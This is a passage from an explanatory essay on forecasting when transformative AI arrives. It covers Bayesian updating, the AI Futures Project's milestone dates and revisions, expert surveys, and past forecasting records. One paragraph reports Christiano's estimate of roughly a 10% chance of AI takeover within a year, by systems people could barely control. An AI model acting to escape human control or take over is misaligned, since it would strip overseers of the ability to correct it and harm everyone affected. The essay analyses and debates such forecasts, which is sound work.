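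Much of the gain in developers' output didn't reach users. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. The number of new apps in the main app stores rose somewhat, but total app use didn't. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

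This is the best direct evidence for weak links, and it comes from an industry with few legal or physical obstacles. But people have limited time for their phones, so better apps may replace older ones without increasing total use. The study also can't show what would happen if agents became good at reviewing and releasing code, or at judging what people want. Its estimate of σ is based on the tools developers had, and σ could rise as agents take over more of the process.

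### Why weak effects fit both views

Suppose AI now does 1% of the economy's work. If its share doubles every year, it will do 4% in two years and 64% in six. If its share instead rises by one percentage point a year, it will do 3% in two years and 7% in six. Both paths reach 2% after one year and are only one percentage point apart after two, a gap far too small to detect in productivity figures.

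Jones and Tonetti found the same problem in their simulations. In the version based on ordinary business, the results look the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people. Small effects so far rule out the view that present systems are already transforming the economy, but they provide little evidence about what would happen with a system that could do the remaining tasks.

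### What each side expects in 2027 and 2028

The joint statement came out of a July 2025 workshop, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Both sides thought the world of early 2029 would probably look much like that of 2025, with most people still in work. Both thought AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI probably wouldn't make scientific discoveries independently by then. OpenAI's October manuscripts already cast doubt on that expectation, at least in mathematics.

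The fast view predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and that the economy will follow soon after. It doesn't require unusual growth by 2028, so two more years of ordinary productivity figures wouldn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to hold back both the technology and its effects, even if AI improves its own design. They say 2027 will be "pretty much like the world in 2025" and decline to describe 2035. If a company does fully automate its research in 2028, the next year or two would directly test both views.

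Revenue could distinguish them sooner. If annual revenue of $100 billion quadrupled each year for two years, it would reach $1.6 trillion, more than 1% of world output. Narayanan and Kapoor have given no revenue forecast, but customers would hardly pay that much for a technology they were still learning to use. With growth of 50% a year, revenue would instead reach $225 billion. The industry would still be very large, but its growth would be much more like the spread of earlier technologies.

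## How forecasters turn this evidence into dates

AI's small economic effects so far fit both a fast and a slow future, so forecasters rely mostly on other evidence. They need some way to decide how far each new result should move them, and Bayes' rule provides one. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the forecast is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

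Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI within five years a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns of a result she thinks is three times as likely if transformative AI is that close as if it isn't. Her odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. These numbers are invented, and few forecasters do the calculation explicitly, but the same reasoning explains why a striking result should change a forecast very little if it is about as likely either way.

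However impressive a result feels, it should change a forecaster's estimate only according to the ratio of the chances that the fast and slow views gave it. In a joint statement, members of the *AI 2027* team and their critics Narayanan and Kapoor both thought AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. If the fast view gave a particular benchmark a 90% chance of saturation by then and the slow view gave it 75%, the ratio is 1.2, and the forecaster's 20% credence in the fast view rises only to 23%. A less impressive result could change her estimate much more. Suppose software firms began to release twice as many products because agents had learned to review code. If the fast view gave that a 30% chance and the slow view gave it 5%, the ratio would be 6, and her 20% would rise to 60%.

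She also can't count every benchmark as separate evidence. Five results with a ratio of 3 each would take her from 20% to 98% if they were independent. But one new model usually raises the scores on all five, because the tests draw on similar skills. After seeing the first score, she would expect the other four under either view. If each of those four has a ratio of only 1.1, she ends at 52%.

People who agree about the strength of the evidence can still give very different forecasts if they started with different probabilities. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a 5% probability to 14% and a 50% probability to 75%.

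### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its calculations in unusual detail. It brought its dates forward on 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The group forecasts three milestones:

- An *automated coder* (AC) is AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.
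- A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

These are all abilities, so turning a date for any of them into a date for transformative AI still requires premise 6.

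Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) all expect an SAR in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group is urging companies and governments to slow it, so its forecast without that assumption should be somewhat later.

#### From a staff survey to a date

In August the group published a calculation that is simple enough to do by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with coding uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate:

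months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the result by less than four months. The doubling time matters more. Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for one unusually capable model, imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which brings the date forward to November 2027. The present uplift matters most. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of the results from METR's follow-up trial, as roughly a lower bound for it, and starting there would delay the automated coder until spring 2030. The two most important inputs therefore depend largely on what engineers believe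 about their own speed, which they have misjudged before.

#### Six estimates for an SAR

METR's estimates imply that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In November the group used this figure and other evidence to date an SAR in six ways:

| Method | How it works | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
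| Labour uplift | Extends staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software improvement sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
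| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The first method treats research taste as the last ability AI needs before it can replace researchers. It assumes that progress continues at its recent, faster pace without speeding up further. The labour and automation methods also leave out any further speed-up, which could make their dates too late. But Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff reports of uplift may be too optimistic.

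The last method uses the group's model to simulate many possible futures, each with its own assumptions about how AI affects research. The group kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and took their median date. When it also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because most of the simulations that had passed the first test grew faster than 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

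Most of the estimates fall within about a year of one another, but they are not independent, because several rely on evidence from the same company. The evidence of acceleration, the staff reports and the automation ratings all come from Anthropic, whose own models made the ratings. If progress at Anthropic is a poor guide to how soon AI can replace researchers, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

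The February date also relies on a doubtful starting point. In the median simulation that the group kept, AI matched a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026. But OpenAI's researchers complained that autumn that agents lacked taste, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. These accounts don't refute the assumption, since a typical researcher may not have many excellent ideas either, but they are a reason to trust the later dates more.

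#### What a model's surprise should teach

The group's model had not predicted anything like METR's result. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

AI's help may have grown faster than the group thought possible. METR's estimate, which is very uncertain, could also be too high. Or the model may be wrong in a way that no choice of inputs would fix.

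The possibility that the model is badly wrong deserves more weight after a surprising result. Suppose a forecaster had given that possibility a 10% chance, and thought METR's result had a 30% chance of occurring if the model was badly wrong and a 4% chance if it was sound. After seeing the result, the forecaster would put the chance that the model is badly wrong at about 45%.

Filtering doesn't help with this problem, because every surviving simulation has the same structure. Some may match the November figure for the wrong reasons and then be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no strong conclusion. Moving the date earlier is reasonable, but the range of plausible dates should also widen.

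Zvi Mowshowitz argues in TheZvi that many people should have revised their forecasts months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid internal progress. Anthropic published its estimate of at least 1.5-fold in September, too late for the group's August forecast but with plenty of time for other forecasters to react before November.

### How the group's dates have moved

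*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author worked on the scenario, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was no longer his median. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the article suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

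| When Kokotajlo made the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

Some press coverage overstated the first change, which moved the dates later. According to Longterm Wiki, the group complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent compared its old most likely year with its new median. The two can easily differ. For example, someone who gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the remaining 45% spread over later years and never, has 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median.

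However, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding. METR's report eleven months later is evidence against that lower expectation in particular.

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), moved the dates earlier for several reasons, including METR's revised tasks and the results of newer models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.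 Lowering it was a judgment about what the milestone requires, so a reader less impressed by the model could reasonably keep the three-year requirement.

Medians also don't show how unsure forecasters are. In August, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was far narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median for an SAR then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report, according to TheZvi.

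Good forecasters may revise their dates often, but their revisions should go in both directions, because a forecaster who can predict that her next revision will be towards an earlier date should make it now. All of the group's revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates, which is weak evidence that it had been reacting too slowly.

### Other forecasts

#### Surveys and panels before METR's report

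In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports the 2023 result as a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The answers depended heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in the same survey when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The survey also took place a year before the first reasoning models.

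The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

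Forecasters on Metaculus expect it much sooner. In late July 2026, their median was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The general system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, so that forecast depends partly on robotics. Earlier in the year, *Futures of Intelligence* listed medians of February 2028 and July 2033. The easier milestone has therefore moved six months later and the harder one nine months earlier, which doesn't look like a general shift towards earlier dates.

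#### Judgments after METR's report

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and later led AI safety work for the US government, gave some of the shortest dates. In an interview on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have little chance of controlling. He also thought the risk of an AI takeover within that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself.

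In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases can supply a number for takeover risk, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Readers can't redo his estimate with different inputs, as they can with the AI Futures Project's, so they have to judge his arguments and how reliable his judgment has been.

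Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration METR found would lead to superintelligence within a year. She, Christiano and the AI Futures Project were all reacting to the same report, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Mother Jones reported that even in the AI safety community, most people think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

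The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Mowshowitz thinks an SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation.

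#### Doubters without dates

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The same month, Marcus disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Before METR's report came out, Naam wrote that he saw no sign of a sudden explosion to superintelligence "anytime soon". He had read METR's findings by the time he wrote his November essay on OpenAI's data, and he held the same view there.

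None of these statements includes a year, so they are harder to score than a forecast with a specific year, such as 2027. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. His claims about horizons on real work can at least be tested if OpenAI publishes new figures.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good's and Moravec's early dates also passed without the machines they described. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals are still training them.

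Simon had almost no measurements to extrapolate from, whereas today's forecasters have years of data on what models can do. But he also made the mistake of assuming that success at logic puzzles and games would soon extend to everything else, and premise 2 is today's version of that assumption.

More recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected much less than happened. AI experts came closer but still underestimated the pace, as did Todd in the numbers he published in March 2025. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

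That record is mainly about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It would be reasonable to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but by less than the benchmark errors alone suggest, because experts can underestimate every test score and still be right that tests are a poor guide to how well AI can do real work.

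Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will soon reach its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says a more precise forecast, with intermediate predictions to check before then, would have been better. It tries to define the forecast well enough to test, and judges it unlikely to come true.

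#### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contained many specific predictions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared them with events and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July the measured pace looked more like 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

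These percentages can shift a date by many months. If the scenario put an event in April 2027, two years after publication, a pace of 65% would delay it until about May 2028, and a pace of 90% only until July 2027. The percentage also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were also grading their own work, although anyone can check the predictions against the record.

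In November the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, even though measured progress had been behind it. This could be because a given level of capability helps research more than the authors assumed in 2025, or because METR's estimate is too high.

#### Better on technology than on politics

Kokotajlo had already made detailed predictions in 2021, in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions largely held up. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run of 2024 was close. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed.

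This is good evidence of skill, because he published the predictions years before the events. It supports his judgment about premises 1 and 4 much more than about how fast the economy will change or whether governments will intervene. Nardo expects politics and the economy to affect AI's course more from now on, which would make technical forecasting skill less useful.

#### If 2027 is uneventful

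A quiet 2027 would be evidence against the recent warnings, but it wouldn't prove them worthless, as TheZvi predicts in *AI #194* that some people will claim. Suppose one forecaster gave an SAR in 2027 a 55% chance and another gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, Bayes' rule implies that the odds that the first is the better guide should fall by about half, because the first gave that outcome 45% and the second gave it 95%. If it does arrive, those odds should rise elevenfold.

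### Where the forecasters part

Few of these forecasters deny that measured capability has risen fast. LeCun disagrees with the others about premise 4, because if language models can't reach human-level intelligence, more progress of the same kind won't lead there. Naam and Marcus mainly dispute premise 2. Naam acknowledges that even a hundredfold gap between forecasts and real work is only about seven doublings, so his case for a long wait depends on his claim that the gap is growing.

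Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters define their targets differently. Neither an SAR nor AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it requires robots, whereas AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones. A person could expect an SAR in 2027 and still think 2047, the AI Impacts date, is reasonable for machines that can do every task.

The people who have thought most about the feedback loop disagree about premise 5. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together on 27 November. They disagreed most about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software fast enough on a fixed stock of chips to make, for example, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such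 as the need for huge amounts of training data to disappear quickly once AI automates research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for that much confidence.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, takes a position between theirs and the doubters'. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they lack basic abilities to learn, and he disagrees with people who expect present systems to automate all office work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will improve itself. So someone can accept much of the case against premise 2 today and still forecast an early date.

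Forecasters divide differently over premise 6. Erdil co-wrote the paper that defended explosive growth from AI that can do any job, so his later dates don't come from doubts about such AI's economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept Patel's date for expert-level AI in the laboratory and still expect most people's work in 2030 to look much as it does now.

The gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil is smaller than their conclusions make it seem. If their estimates are 55% and 15%, their odds differ by a factor of about seven. Erdil would therefore move to 55% after a single result that was seven times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on his own. Such a result might be a well-documented case in which AI agents chose their own line of research, carried it out without help and substantially improved a leading model.
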